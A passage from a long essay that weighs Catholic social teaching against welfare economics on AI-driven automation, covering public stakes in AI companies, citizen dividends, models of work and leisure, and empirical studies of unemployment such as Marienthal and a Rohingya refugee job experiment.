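Milder versions have more powerful backers. President Trump said in June 2026 that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, although Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has suggested universal capital accounts or a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for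 labour.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government whose citizens got an annual cheque from AI companies would have a reason to treat those companies leniently. Sanders's bill bans bailouts, but that removes only the most obvious form of this conflict of interest.

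Catholic teaching doesn't settle whether a government may take half of a company's stock. Leo XIII called it unjust to tax away more than is fair, and Pius XI allowed the state to reserve for itself kinds of property that give private owners too much power. Under Sanders's plan, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises a worry much like John Paul II's about the officials who manage state property.

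### A fund that pays $12,000 a year

A fund earning a real return of 4% needs $300,000 (12,000 ÷ 0.04) to pay one adult $12,000 a year forever. Doing this for 267 million American adults would take about $80 trillion, more than two-fifths of the roughly $180 trillion net worth of all American households in late 2025.

| What the public owns | Value per adult | Yearly income at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
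| Sanders's fund ($7 trillion) | $26,000 | $1,050 |
| All the stock of the same companies ($14 trillion) | $52,000 | $2,100 |
| A fund that pays $12,000 | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Even if the public owned the AI companies outright, each adult would receive about a sixth of the target. If the public owned half of the stock, the companies would have to become more than eleven times as valuable to reach it. The size of the fund needed also depends heavily on the return, falling from $400,000 per adult at 3% to $240,000 at 5%.

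A dividend that people could live on would require a public share in the whole economy, including land, housing and ordinary companies. A government that took $80 trillion from existing owners would come close to what Leo XIII condemned. But if automation tripled the country's wealth, the same $80 trillion would be only about a seventh of the total. The fund would therefore be easier to afford under extreme automation, when people would need it most, provided that the government acquired its stake before prices rose or could tax the gains afterwards.

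A government could also build up the stakes slowly. A deposit of $148,000 at birth would grow to $300,000 by age 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, this would cost about $530 billion annually, roughly a tenth of federal tax revenue. The first children would start to draw their $12,000 in the mid-2040s, and a translator who lost her job in 2026 would get nothing.

Norway shows that a country can accumulate this much. Its oil fund holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or more than $350,000 each. But building the fund took three decades of oil revenue, and the government spends the income on its budget rather than paying it to residents. Fortune (2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have likewise used their funds mainly for education. Alaska does pay residents a dividend, in recent years mostly between $1,000 and $2,000, but politicians have repeatedly cut it to fund public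 services. A dividend from a public fund is therefore not much safer from political cuts than a basic income paid from taxes. Politicians can less easily take money held in personal accounts, but the owners can more easily spend it.

### Responsibility or only money

Pius XI denied that only labour entitles people to an income, so a dividend is not suspect merely because it is income without work. If an heir may live partly on dividends, a bus driver may too. It is harder to say whether ownership would give the driver any of the responsibility that the popes value in work.

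In section 15 of *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II wrote that a worker wants to know he is working "for himself", even on something owned in common. A farmer on her own land has this knowledge, because she decides what to plant and lives with the result. A member of a Mondragon cooperative has some of it. Someone with an index fund has none, because he neither works with the machines he owns nor decides anything about them, so Leo XIII's observation that people work harder on what belongs to them does not apply to him.

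Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public stakes in companies have civic benefits that critics overlook. Citizens who own part of an AI company might well take more interest in what it does. But each would be one of 267 million owners, and their only say would come through electing the president and senators who choose the commissioners. In Alaska, candidates have campaigned on the size of the dividend, and voters seem to care more about that than about how the fund invests.

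Catholic teaching attaches duties to ownership itself. Pius XI wrote in paragraph 50 of *Quadragesimo Anno* that owners may not do as they please with income beyond what they need to live decently. In the next paragraph he praised those who spend large incomes on creating jobs that produce useful goods. Someone who used her wealth this way would carry responsibility without having an employer. But a person living on $12,000 a year has hardly any surplus to be responsible for, so spreading capital evenly would leave each owner with very little of this kind of responsibility.

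The money could still help people find responsibility elsewhere. With $12,000 a year, the carpenter could keep her workshop open even if the furniture factory undercut her, as long as a few neighbours wanted her chairs. She would own her tools, make her own decisions and answer to her customers, which is close to what Belloc and Chesterton hoped for. The dividend would only help her afford this, and a basic income of the same amount would do so equally well.

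Small groups that own property together come closer to giving people responsibility through ownership. John Paul II recommended a wide range of such groups, which would be independent of the government and have members who took an active part. In *AI Is the New Gilded Age. Pope Leo Has a Plan*, journalist Nathan Schneider (2026) similarly connects Leo XIV's encyclical with new alternatives to the big AI firms. Suppose 500 residents of a village owned an automated bakery and power plant. They could decide whether to keep a human baker, what to charge and how to spend the surplus. If a board of nine ran both, and each member served one three-year term, 135 people would serve over 45 years. The other residents would have an annual meeting and a share of the profits, but no regular tasks.

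## How welfare economics values work

Most economists would not consider villagers deprived if they share the bakery's profits but have no tasks in it. Welfare economics ranks policies by their effects on people's well-being, usually measured by their own preferences. In its simplest model of work, people take jobs for the money and would rather have free time, so a villager who gets the profits without the tasks has both the money and the free time.

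### Work as a cost

In the textbook model, a person's well-being is u(c) − v(h), where u(c) is the well-being she gets from what she consumes and v(h) is the well-being she loses by working h hours. Each extra euro adds a little less to her well-being than the one before, and each extra hour of work takes away a little more. She works until the pay for one more hour is worth as much to her as the free time she would give up.

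The father in the earlier example earns 2,400 a month checking invoices, which a machine could do for 300. If the community pays him 2,400 to stay at home, somebody has to spend 300 on the machine, but he gains 160 hours of free time a month. If he values that time at 5 an hour, it is worth 800 to him, and the net gain is 500. In this model, automation with full compensation is a gain whenever the machine costs less than the free time is worth.

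The economist Alex Tabarrok takes a similarly relaxed view of mass automation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* that Tabarrok thinks 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Either way, people work 40% fewer hours than if everyone worked five days, and the remaining question is who gets the time off and the money. But even the textbook model favours the three-day week. The fifth day of work is a greater burden on a person than the first, so sharing the remaining hours among equally able workers leaves them better off in total than giving some people five days and others none.

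The argument depends on somebody actually paying the compensation. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. By that test, automating the port would be an improvement even if the dockers got nothing. The textbook model doesn't require its defenders to accept this test, and the best of them don't accept it.

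### Working for nothing

The obvious objection is that many people like their work. Economists can accommodate this by adding a term m(h) for everything a person gets from working apart from pay, such as purpose, company and a routine. Her well-being becomes

u(c) − v(h) + m(h)

and at a wage w she works until

w·u′(c) + m′(h) = v′(h),

where u′(c) is the value to her of one more euro, and m′(h) and v′(h) are the meaning and the cost of one more hour. If the wage falls to zero, the first term disappears. She still works if m′(0) is greater than v′(0), meaning that the first hour gives her more than it takes.

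Suppose a librarian earns €20 an hour and can choose how many hours she works. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an extra euro is always worth the same to her.

| Hours already worked this week | Meaning of one more hour | Cost in free time | Lowest hourly pay she would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €14 | €4 | None (she would pay up to €10) |
| 10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| 20 | €6 | €16 | €10 |
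| 30 | €2 | €22 | €20 |

At €20 an hour she works 30 hours a week. If software takes over the catalogue and the library can no longer pay her, she works ten hours a week unpaid and spends the rest of her time on something else.

The librarian would gain more from cash than from a subsidy that brought her back to 30 hours a week. The subsidy would have to be €20 an hour, which would cost taxpayers €600 a week. She values the free time she would lose by working the extra 20 hours at €200 more than the meaning she would gain, so the subsidy would leave her only €400 better off. If the government gave her the €600 in cash, she would be €600 better off and would still work the ten hours she enjoys. Meaning is therefore not enough to justify encouraging people to work, because the librarian already takes it into account when she chooses her hours.

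Employers also take a worker's enjoyment of her job into account, up to a point. A worker who loves her job will accept less pay to keep it, so a machine has to be cheaper than her reduced wage before it replaces her. This protects her only if her pay can fall, which minimum wages and collective agreements often prevent. The example also assumes that a library will accept her as an unpaid helper, but she would still need a desk and supervision, and a manager with good software might prefer to do without her.

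### When a government should encourage work

Economists do have reasons to subsidise work, but they all require something to go wrong with people's choices.

The usual one is an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others. The librarian's regular visitors may enjoy her company, but she has no reason to count their enjoyment when she decides whether to come in.

A coordination failure is slightly different. Twenty retired joiners might each be glad to spend two days a week in a shared workshop if ten others came, but if nobody else comes, each is right to stay at home. An organiser for the first few months may be all the workshop needs. The automation race described by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas is similar in that each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off, but no organiser could end it because every firm would still gain by automating.

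People can also be wrong about what is good for them. A man who has lived alone since his divorce may think a job would only tire him, when he would be much happier with colleagues. Economists call the neglected benefit an internality, because it goes to the person who makes the choice.

Suppose that each hour the librarian works is worth €3 to other people, and that she underestimates its meaning to herself by €2. Without a subsidy, she would work eight hours unpaid. Counting both of these benefits, the best number is 13, and a subsidy of €5 an hour would lead her to work that many. Larger externalities would justify a larger subsidy, but someone would have to show that they exist. To justify restoring her 30 hours on these grounds, an economist would have to find €20 an hour in benefits that she overlooks.

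### The order in which work ends

The most thorough treatment of these questions is Korinek and Juelfs's *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). Their main concern is that labour could become economically redundant, meaning that machines could do people's work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. They note that this can happen even if some jobs still need people. If an economy needs only one worker to switch on the machines each morning, everyone will compete for that job, and its wage will fall below subsistence.

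They then imagine a planner who can assign work and income to everyone and wants to maximise total well-being, counting each person equally. Slightly simplified, the planner chooses each person's consumption cᵢ and hours hᵢ to maximise

Σ [u(cᵢ) − v(hᵢ)], subject to Σ cᵢ = F(Σ wᵢhᵢ, m).

Here wᵢ is person i's productivity, m now stands for the machines, and F is the total output of labour and machines. People can't consume more than they and the machines produce.

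The solution separates income from work completely. Everyone consumes the same amount, because an extra euro does the most good for whoever has the least. Work goes to people according to their productivity, and anyone below a threshold does none. The threshold is v′(0) divided by the value of what one more unit of labour produces, so it rises as people get richer and an extra euro matters less to them.

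Suppose a surgeon produces €40 an hour, a bookkeeper €20 and a cleaner €10, and that the value of an extra euro halves whenever a person's income above subsistence doubles. With an arbitrary starting point, the planner would phase out work as follows.

| Everyone's monthly income above subsistence | Least productive hour worth working | Who works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €1,000 | €8 | All three |
| €1,500 | €12 | Surgeon and bookkeeper |
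| €3,000 | €24 | Surgeon |
| €6,000 | €48 | Nobody |

In Korinek and Juelfs's ideal allocation, a cleaner stops working before a surgeon does. She values an afternoon off as much as the surgeon, but society gives up less when she takes it, so they say that people like her have a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure. The cleaner ends up better off than the surgeon because she has the same income and more free time. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that make people with low productivity work for their benefits.

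This planner is only a benchmark, because no government can see how productive people could be, and surgeons taxed down to a cleaner's income would have no reason to reveal that they can perform surgery. But the benchmark shows how much present inequality a utilitarian has to explain. In the United States, people at the 90th percentile consume about four times as much as people at the tenth. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, Korinek and Juelfs calculate that a planner would choose that gap only if she cared 16 times as much about the richer person as about the poorer one.

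There is a good moral case for this picture, and it overlaps with Catholic teaching more than its language suggests. Like Leo XIV, the planner does not treat efficient people as worth more. She gives the same income to a person who can produce nothing as to a person who can produce a great deal, without asking either to justify the payment, and few Catholic proposals go that far.

### Jobs that nobody needs done

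Korinek and Juelfs account for work's other rewards, which economists call amenities, much as the m(h) term does. The planner then phases out work based on satisfaction as well as productivity, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. If someone's amenities are large enough, the planner never phases out her work, even if she is "useless in the production of output".

Korinek and Juelfs also ask how much money would make up for losing a job altogether. The librarian on €20 an hour earns €600 a week and would need €450 to give up work, because she would get her free time back. At €5 an hour she would work 15 hours and earn €75, but would need €112.50 to stop. For some people no sum would be enough. Korinek and Juelfs think most workers could be compensated with less than their wage. They cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide are not engaged in their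 jobs, but this is weak support because a bored clerk may still depend on the job for company.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asks workers directly. In his model, the payment that would persuade someone to leave a job is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α,

where M is the salary, N_W and N_NW are the non-monetary benefits of working and of not working, and α is the value of money to that person. If work has more to offer than life outside it, replacing the salary in full still leaves a loss. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. One-fifth of workers said they would stay in their jobs even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. Most would go for their full salary or less, and the median was 80% even among people who mainly valued the work itself. People who worked mainly for pay would leave for 70%, although the model implies they would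 want about 100%. The textbook model explains this better, because free time is worth something to them.

The survey question was about giving up one's present job, not about living in an economy where nobody could find another. More than half of the people who worked mainly for status said they would start a business or look for a different job. Mass automation might remove both options, so the survey probably understates what these people would need.

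A Catholic can make the more basic objection that all these models treat meaning as something a worker gets from her hours, whatever the hours produce. If the popes are defending contribution, much of the meaning comes from somebody needing the result. The librarian's first hour may be worth €14 to her because readers can't find the books without her. Once software can find them, the hour may be worth €2 to her, and she stays at home. In that case the freedom to work unpaid doesn't protect her, because automation has removed the need she would have worked to meet.

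An economist could add this to the model by making m depend on what the work is worth to others. This would strengthen the case that automation has uncounted costs but weaken the case for subsidised jobs, since a subsidy can't make anyone need the work. It would favour activities that people still want a person to do.

Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs nostalgic and doubt that there will be enough of them. They suggest that a robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one might fill the role perfectly well. The example would not persuade a Catholic, who believes that only an ordained man can say Mass. It leaves out that some roles depend on who does the work, so a machine that performed better would not be a substitute.

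### Income without conditions

Because government planners can't implement the ideal allocation, Korinek and Juelfs turn to insurance. They write that if people could have insured themselves against every risk since the beginning of time, Adam and Eve could have covered all their descendants against technological change. No such market exists, and the median American family's net worth is about two years' income, so if labour became redundant, most families would soon have nothing to live on. Governments therefore have to provide the insurance.

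For now they prefer benefits aimed at people with low incomes, without a work requirement. They show that these benefits also help people who keep working. When some workers can afford to cut their hours, employers have to offer the rest higher wages and better conditions. Conor Kelly hoped a basic income would provide this same power to refuse, which they derive from supply and demand.

They would replace targeted benefits with a basic income if labour did become redundant, because nearly everyone would then need support. They suggest introducing a small basic income early and linking it to the part of national income that does not come from wages, so that it would grow automatically as machines replaced workers. Ideally, everyone in the world would get it. In 2022, $100 a year for each of the world's 7.9 billion people would have cost about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned.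 Pope Francis had made a similar proposal the year before.

They would impose a work requirement only if work had externalities or internalities that people could agree on, and if there were no better way to provide the same benefits. They think both conditions are hard to meet. For example, someone who needs company might do better in a choir than in a compulsory job. They accept that governments may need to support jobs during the transition for people who want them, but they expect a later generation to flourish without work.

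### Keynes and his successors

Economists have discussed that later generation for almost a century. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, published in 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off in a hundred years. He coined the phrase "technological unemployment" for job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought the problem would be temporary. *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI*, published in The Daily Economy, recounts that he expected a 15-hour week and thought humanity's "permanent problem" would be how to use its leisure once it was free from economic cares.

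BI Norwegian Business School (2026) judges that Keynes was wrong about human behaviour. He was roughly right about wealth, but full-time workers in rich countries still usually work more than 35 hours a week. One explanation is that people want to earn more than their neighbours. Korinek and Juelfs list this as a negative externality of work, since when one person gets ahead, someone else falls behind. If this externality is large, a government should discourage long hours rather than reward them.

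Keynes was closer to the popes than his reputation suggests. He hoped that once people had enough, they could return to the traditional religious view that avarice is a vice and the love of money detestable. Much like Josef Pieper, he also feared that people trained for generations to strive would not know how to enjoy themselves. But Keynes saw work as a habit that humanity would have to unlearn, and he suggested three-hour shifts to satisfy whatever remained of that habit.

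Economists writing about AI in 2025 and 2026 have been less confident that the habit is all there is to it. The American economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, separates life satisfaction, which rises with income, from a sense of meaning, which income does little to increase. In the model's terms, more u(c) will not produce more m. She is hopeful because the link between meaning and paid work is fairly recent and was never universal. Women whom employers shut out of paid work found meaning as parents, friends and neighbours. A Catholic could agree with all of this, since John Paul II counted raising children as work.

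Frey (2026) is gloomier. He recalls Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a few engineers run the machines and everyone else has food and housing from the state but nothing to do. Leo XIV describes nearly the same society in paragraph 154. Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) conclude in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* that money alone is far from enough for well-being without work, and that well-being depends greatly on whether people chose to stop working. Economists and popes now largely agree that a basic income would not replace everything work provides, but they disagree about why the missing part counts as a loss.

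### What people want and what is good for them

In welfare economics, losing work harms people insofar as it keeps them from getting what they want, or what they would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Catholic teaching, by contrast, holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

The two standards usually agree, but they would disagree about a healthy man of 40 who lives on a dividend and plays video games all day. He has no dependants and harms nobody. He has tried working, understands what he is missing and will be content until he dies at 85. An economist would have no grounds for calling this a mistake. Leo XIV would say that the man has missed something that belongs to a human life, because he has used none of his abilities for anyone else. In Leo's view, he would not be worth less than other people, but his life would have gone less well than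 it could have.

Preferences are a less reliable guide to well-being than they seem, because people adapt to what they can get. Someone who has failed to find work for ten years may stop wanting it, and an economist who then records a preference for leisure is counting the damage as a benefit. AI makes this problem worse. In the Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh warns that economists infer well-being from people's choices while AI systems increasingly help form the preferences behind them. If a companion chatbot keeps a lonely man talking for six hours a day, his decision not to look for a job tells us less about what is good for him. Leigh concludes that choices remain useful evidence, but in a narrower range of cases.

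This is a reason to doubt what some preferences show, but it does not prove that the popes have the right account of the good. Some of their views about particular lives have aged badly. Pius XI thought a mother's place was with her children, but few Catholics would now want a government to discourage a mother from becoming a surgeon for that reason.

### Sharing out the product afterwards

Economists often separate the question of how to produce things from the question of who should have them. The formal basis for this is the second welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the government first transfers the right amounts of money or property between people. On this view, firms should be free to automate wherever it is profitable, and transfers should be used to make the result fair.

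The theorem assumes that markets are competitive and cover every good and risk, that nobody's choices have externalities, and that firms don't have large economies of scale. It also assumes that transfers don't depend on anything people can change, such as how much they earn. AI fits these assumptions badly. Korinek and Juelfs point out that software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so a competitive price would be close to zero and the developer could never recover its costs. Real governments also violate the assumption about transfers, because they tax income, which affects how much people earn. This is why even secular economists sometimes support a small robot tax.

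Leo XIV's objection in paragraph 162 of *Magnifica Humanitas* would stand even if every condition held. He wants justice at "every phase" of economic activity, as Benedict XVI did in paragraph 37 of *Caritas in Veritate*. Suppose a warehouse sets a pace that will ruin a worker's back by the time she is fifty, and pays her an extra €3 an hour. She knows the risk and accepts gladly. An economist would say the premium covers the harm, since she could have refused. Leo XIV, like Leo XIII, does not think agreement is enough to make terms just. He would say her employer has wronged her anyway, and that no later transfer can make that treatment fair.

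The economist can reasonably reply that forbidding the bargain takes €3 an hour from a woman who wanted it. This reply is stronger if she had other means of support. If she received a basic income, her consent would mean much more than it did for the workers Leo XIII had in mind.

The two traditions also differ over how to measure success. Paragraph 159 of the encyclical is about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for sale, and what should supplement it. Economists have never thought GDP measured well-being. Simon Kuznets, who developed the American national accounts, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could hardly be inferred from its income.

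But they would correct it in a different direction. Suppose automation raises a country's output by 30% while the average working week falls from 40 hours to 10. A textbook economist would say that GDP understates the improvement because it leaves out 30 hours of new free time. Leo XIV would ask what people do with those hours, and if most people were idle against their will, he would say that GDP overstates the improvement. A statistician who added free time to the accounts without asking whether people chose it would make the figure worse by his standard.

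### Capabilities

The capability approach, developed by the Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, lies between these positions. Sen argued that a government should look at what people are able to do and be, rather than at their incomes or how satisfied they say they are. In his best-known example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go hungry, but the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

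The same distinction applies to work. A woman who turns down jobs to paint and a woman whom no employer will hire may both be jobless with the same income, but only the painter has the capability to work. Sen wrote in 1997 that unemployment causes harms that benefits do not repair, including lost skills, lost freedom and exclusion from community life. Nussbaum goes further and lists ten central capabilities that she says every government should secure. One of them, in language close to John Paul II's, includes being able "to work as a human being", using practical reason and forming relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

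Like Catholic teaching, the capability approach judges people's lives by a standard that does not depend on what they have learned to want. By that standard, a man who has stopped hoping for work has lost something even if he no longer minds. But Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity to work and leave adults free not to use it, so she would not object if someone with that opportunity were content to play video games instead. Sen refuses to fix a list of essential capabilities and would leave the choice to public debate.

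Much of what Leo XIV asks of governments fits the capability approach well. In paragraph 154 he makes *access* to work for all the priority, and access is a capability. He differs from Nussbaum mainly in also holding that people ought to use that access. He can hold this as a view about how to live without asking the state to enforce it.

### Who is to say?

The strongest secular objection to Catholic policy on work is that it is paternalistic. Many liberals hold that a state should be neutral, meaning that it should not justify its laws by claiming that one way of life is better than another. Korinek and Juelfs appeal to this idea when they warn that people disagree widely about the benefits of work, and that letting some impose their view on others conflicts with freedom. If a man has enough to live on and would rather fish, it is hard to see why a bishop or an official should make him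 work first.

Liberals who think the state should be neutral about how people live can still favour a work requirement on grounds of fairness. The philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. He thought it unfair to live off other people's work, whatever the merits of surfing. If that objection loses force under mass automation, the only argument left would be that work is good for the surfer, and a neutral state may not use that argument.

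One Catholic reply is that governments already act on views about the good life without forcing anyone to share them. They pay for museums, parks and orchestras, and nobody has to go. A government that funded workshops and paid people to visit the elderly would be acting similarly, as long as people who chose not to take part kept their income. Strict neutralists also object to subsidised orchestras, because the taxes that fund them are compulsory, but few countries have adopted this position.

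Korinek and Juelfs are not neutral themselves. They want policymakers to "craft the right public narrative", in which humanity has completed its economic mission and can retire, and to create customs that give people identity and meaning. They have good reason to want this, since retirement makes many people happier and unemployment makes most people miserable, partly because of what society thinks of each. But a government promotes a view of the good life when it teaches its citizens to see a life without work as a well-earned retirement, just as it would if it taught them to see it as a loss.

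The objection therefore succeeds against only some Catholic policies. It is a strong objection to making a basic income conditional on work, because officials would be using a person's need for food to enforce a contested ideal. But it has little force against giving everyone a real chance to contribute, because someone has to decide which activities to fund, and even a secular ministry would base that decision on some view of what is worth doing.

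### Shared policies

In practice the two traditions often recommend the same thing.

| Policy | A welfare economist's reason | A Catholic reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An income for people whose work is worth little | An extra euro does most good to the poorest | The goods of the earth are meant for everyone |
| Paying people to visit the lonely | The visits have benefits that the visitors overlook | People need to contribute, and the lonely need them |
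| A common day of rest | Free time is worth more when friends are free too | Worship, and limits on the claims of work |
| AI designed to assist workers | It raises wages, so less redistribution is needed | Work should develop the worker |
| A public share in AI companies | It spreads the risks of technological change | Property should serve everyone |

These different reasons could lead to different policies if circumstances changed. Korinek and Juelfs support steering technology in workers' favour only while wages are an important source of income. Acemoglu wants AI that complements people partly because he doubts that governments will compensate those whom AI replaces, so a reliable dividend would weaken his case. It would not weaken Leo XIV's, because he wants people to have something worthwhile to do even when they have enough to live on.

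A common day of rest is a small example of the opposite kind. If most people no longer had jobs, friends could meet on any day, so the economist's reason for protecting Sunday would largely disappear, while the Catholic's reason would remain.

Economists and Catholics could disagree about payments for visits to the lonely if a survey found that neither the visitors nor the people they visited were any happier. The economists would recommend ending the payments. A Catholic would look harder for what the survey had missed, but could not ignore the result forever. The popes also predict that most people without work will fare badly, and if large numbers lived well without it for decades, it would be difficult to keep calling work a requirement of the human condition.

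## Whether people need paid work: the evidence

No large population has lived for decades on a good income without paid work, so nobody can yet check the popes' prediction that most people would fare badly. Researchers have instead studied people who lost their jobs, retired, or received money without having to work for it.

The prediction has two parts. The first is that an income and free time can't replace what people get from working. Patino, an engineering dean at a Jesuit university in Bogotá, argues in *Work without workers?* that losing work to AI is an existential injury as well as an economic one, because it leaves people less room to take responsibility and give something of themselves. The second is that the work has to be a paid job. Patino does not claim this, since he wants societies to recognise raising children and accompanying the elderly as work.

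Testing the first part requires comparing people who work with people who have the same income but no work, and researchers have done this a few times. They have hardly ever made the comparison needed to test the second, between people in jobs and people who do equally useful things without pay.

### A village without its factory

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) says that all but eighty of its 1,500 inhabitants were without work. That seems too high, since the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* gives about half of the workers and three-quarters of the families. Even so, few researchers have seen a community where so many households had lost their wages at once.

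A team from Vienna studied the village between November 1931 and May 1932. Its members did not want to arrive as reporters, so they took notes while handing out clothes, running a sewing class and offering medical advice. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), they gathered records on 478 families, life histories from 62 people and time sheets from 80.

In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that the villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed half as many books from the free library, stopped reading free newspapers, and left political organisations that no longer charged a fee. The researchers also timed people crossing the main street from a hidden position, and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. They concluded that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed, because running a household still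 filled their day. Unpaid tasks that other people needed seem to have protected the women from the men's aimlessness. But some women still missed the factory, and one said that the day she could go back would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

The study can't show how much of the harm came from losing work, because the villagers had also become very poor. Half of their suppers were coffee and a little bread. The researchers sorted people by attitude, and the attitudes closely followed income. The "unbroken", who still made plans, averaged 34 schillings a month, the "resigned" 30 and the "broken" 23. The sorting also seems to have depended heavily on judgement or on whom they counted. Lazarsfeld's early report put 39% of the population in the broken group, while Oeser, summarising the study in 1939, gave 8%.

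The rules for unemployment relief also discouraged people from keeping busy. Anyone who took casual work while drawing relief could lose the money for a long time, and neighbours informed on each other. Jahoda and colleagues counted 9 such denunciations in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 were unfounded. A basic income would have let the villagers take casual work without losing their payments.

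Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. Many of the researchers were socialists, and Marxists at the time expected mass unemployment to produce a revolt. The team's central finding of apathy is more credible because it contradicted that expectation.

### What a job supplies besides pay

Half a century later, Marie Jahoda turned what she had seen into a theory. She argued that besides its obvious function of providing an income, a job has five "latent" functions that nobody needs to intend. It gives the day a timetable, brings people into regular contact with others outside the family, connects them to purposes larger than their own, gives them a status and identity, and requires them to be active.

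Jahoda thought people could also get these things outside a job. A choir has a timetable, for example, and a parish has shared purposes. But she thought no other institution in modern societies provided all five together and gave people a reason to take part as compelling as the need to earn a living. Her argument supports Leo XIV's worry about people without "daily tasks", but it also suggests that guaranteed jobs would work less well in a rich automated economy, where people with an adequate income would no longer need to work for a living.

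The psychological harm of unemployment, which Jahoda wanted to explain, is well established. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Studies that followed people over time found that their mental health worsened after they lost a job and improved after they found one, so the difference does not arise only because people with psychological problems are more likely to be unemployed.

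Psychologists disagree about why unemployment harms people. David Fryer, a critic of Jahoda, argued that it does so mainly by making them poor and leaving them unable to plan. Paul and Moser found that the harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which gives Fryer's view some support. If Fryer is right, a secure income would remove much of the harm.

### Work against equal money

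The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl gave participants work but also raised their incomes, so it did not separate the effects of work from those of money. The clearest way to do that is to give some people a job and others the same money without one. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that did this in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who cannot legally take jobs there. Only 11% of the people in the sample had worked in the previous month, and 78% screened positive for depression.

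The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults, by camp block, to three groups for eight weeks. The first group was given a job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. On about three days a week, they walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed accurate information about how refugees lived. The second group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the third received 50 taka for the same survey.

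The job raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units relative to the third group. The money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. The severity of depression among those with jobs fell by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). This is close to the gap of 0.26 between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which a wish to please the researchers could hardly explain.

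After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. More than half preferred working unpaid to receiving 200 taka for another short survey, although the typical refugee had no savings.

This experiment is the best evidence for the first part of the Catholic claim. Its poor result for money alone is consistent with two reviews of cash payments in poorer countries, which imply gains of about 0.12 and only 0.014 standard deviations from a payment of this size.

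The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether the work had to be a paid job. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised something similar for themselves but had not, and infer that employment gives a task a value it would otherwise lack. But until an organisation asked for the counts, nobody had a use for them. The refugees may have needed to be useful rather than employed, and their willingness to carry on without pay suggests this. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group who received the money regardless and did the counting as volunteers.

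The results also fit Jahoda's list only in part. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, and the researchers found little evidence that social contact or a purpose shared with the community explained the gains. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men felt more valuable with the job and less valuable with money alone, whereas women felt more valuable with either. A belief that men should be breadwinners could explain this difference, so the experiment may partly have measured a social expectation.

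Eight weeks of light work for a considerate employer can't show what ten years of ordinary work would do. The refugees also had few other ways to spend their time, and most had fled a massacre. A retired carpenter in Ohio with a workshop, a car and many friends might gain much less from a job like this.

### Daily mood and life satisfaction

Unemployed Germans seem unhappy with their lives overall but not from day to day. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region in 2008. Participants divided the previous day into episodes, rated their feelings during each one, and later rated their lives as a whole.

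| | Employed | Long-term unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Satisfaction averaged over the day (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Positive feelings minus negative ones | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of the day when the strongest feeling was negative | 15% | 17% |
| Monthly household income after tax | €2,974 | €888 |

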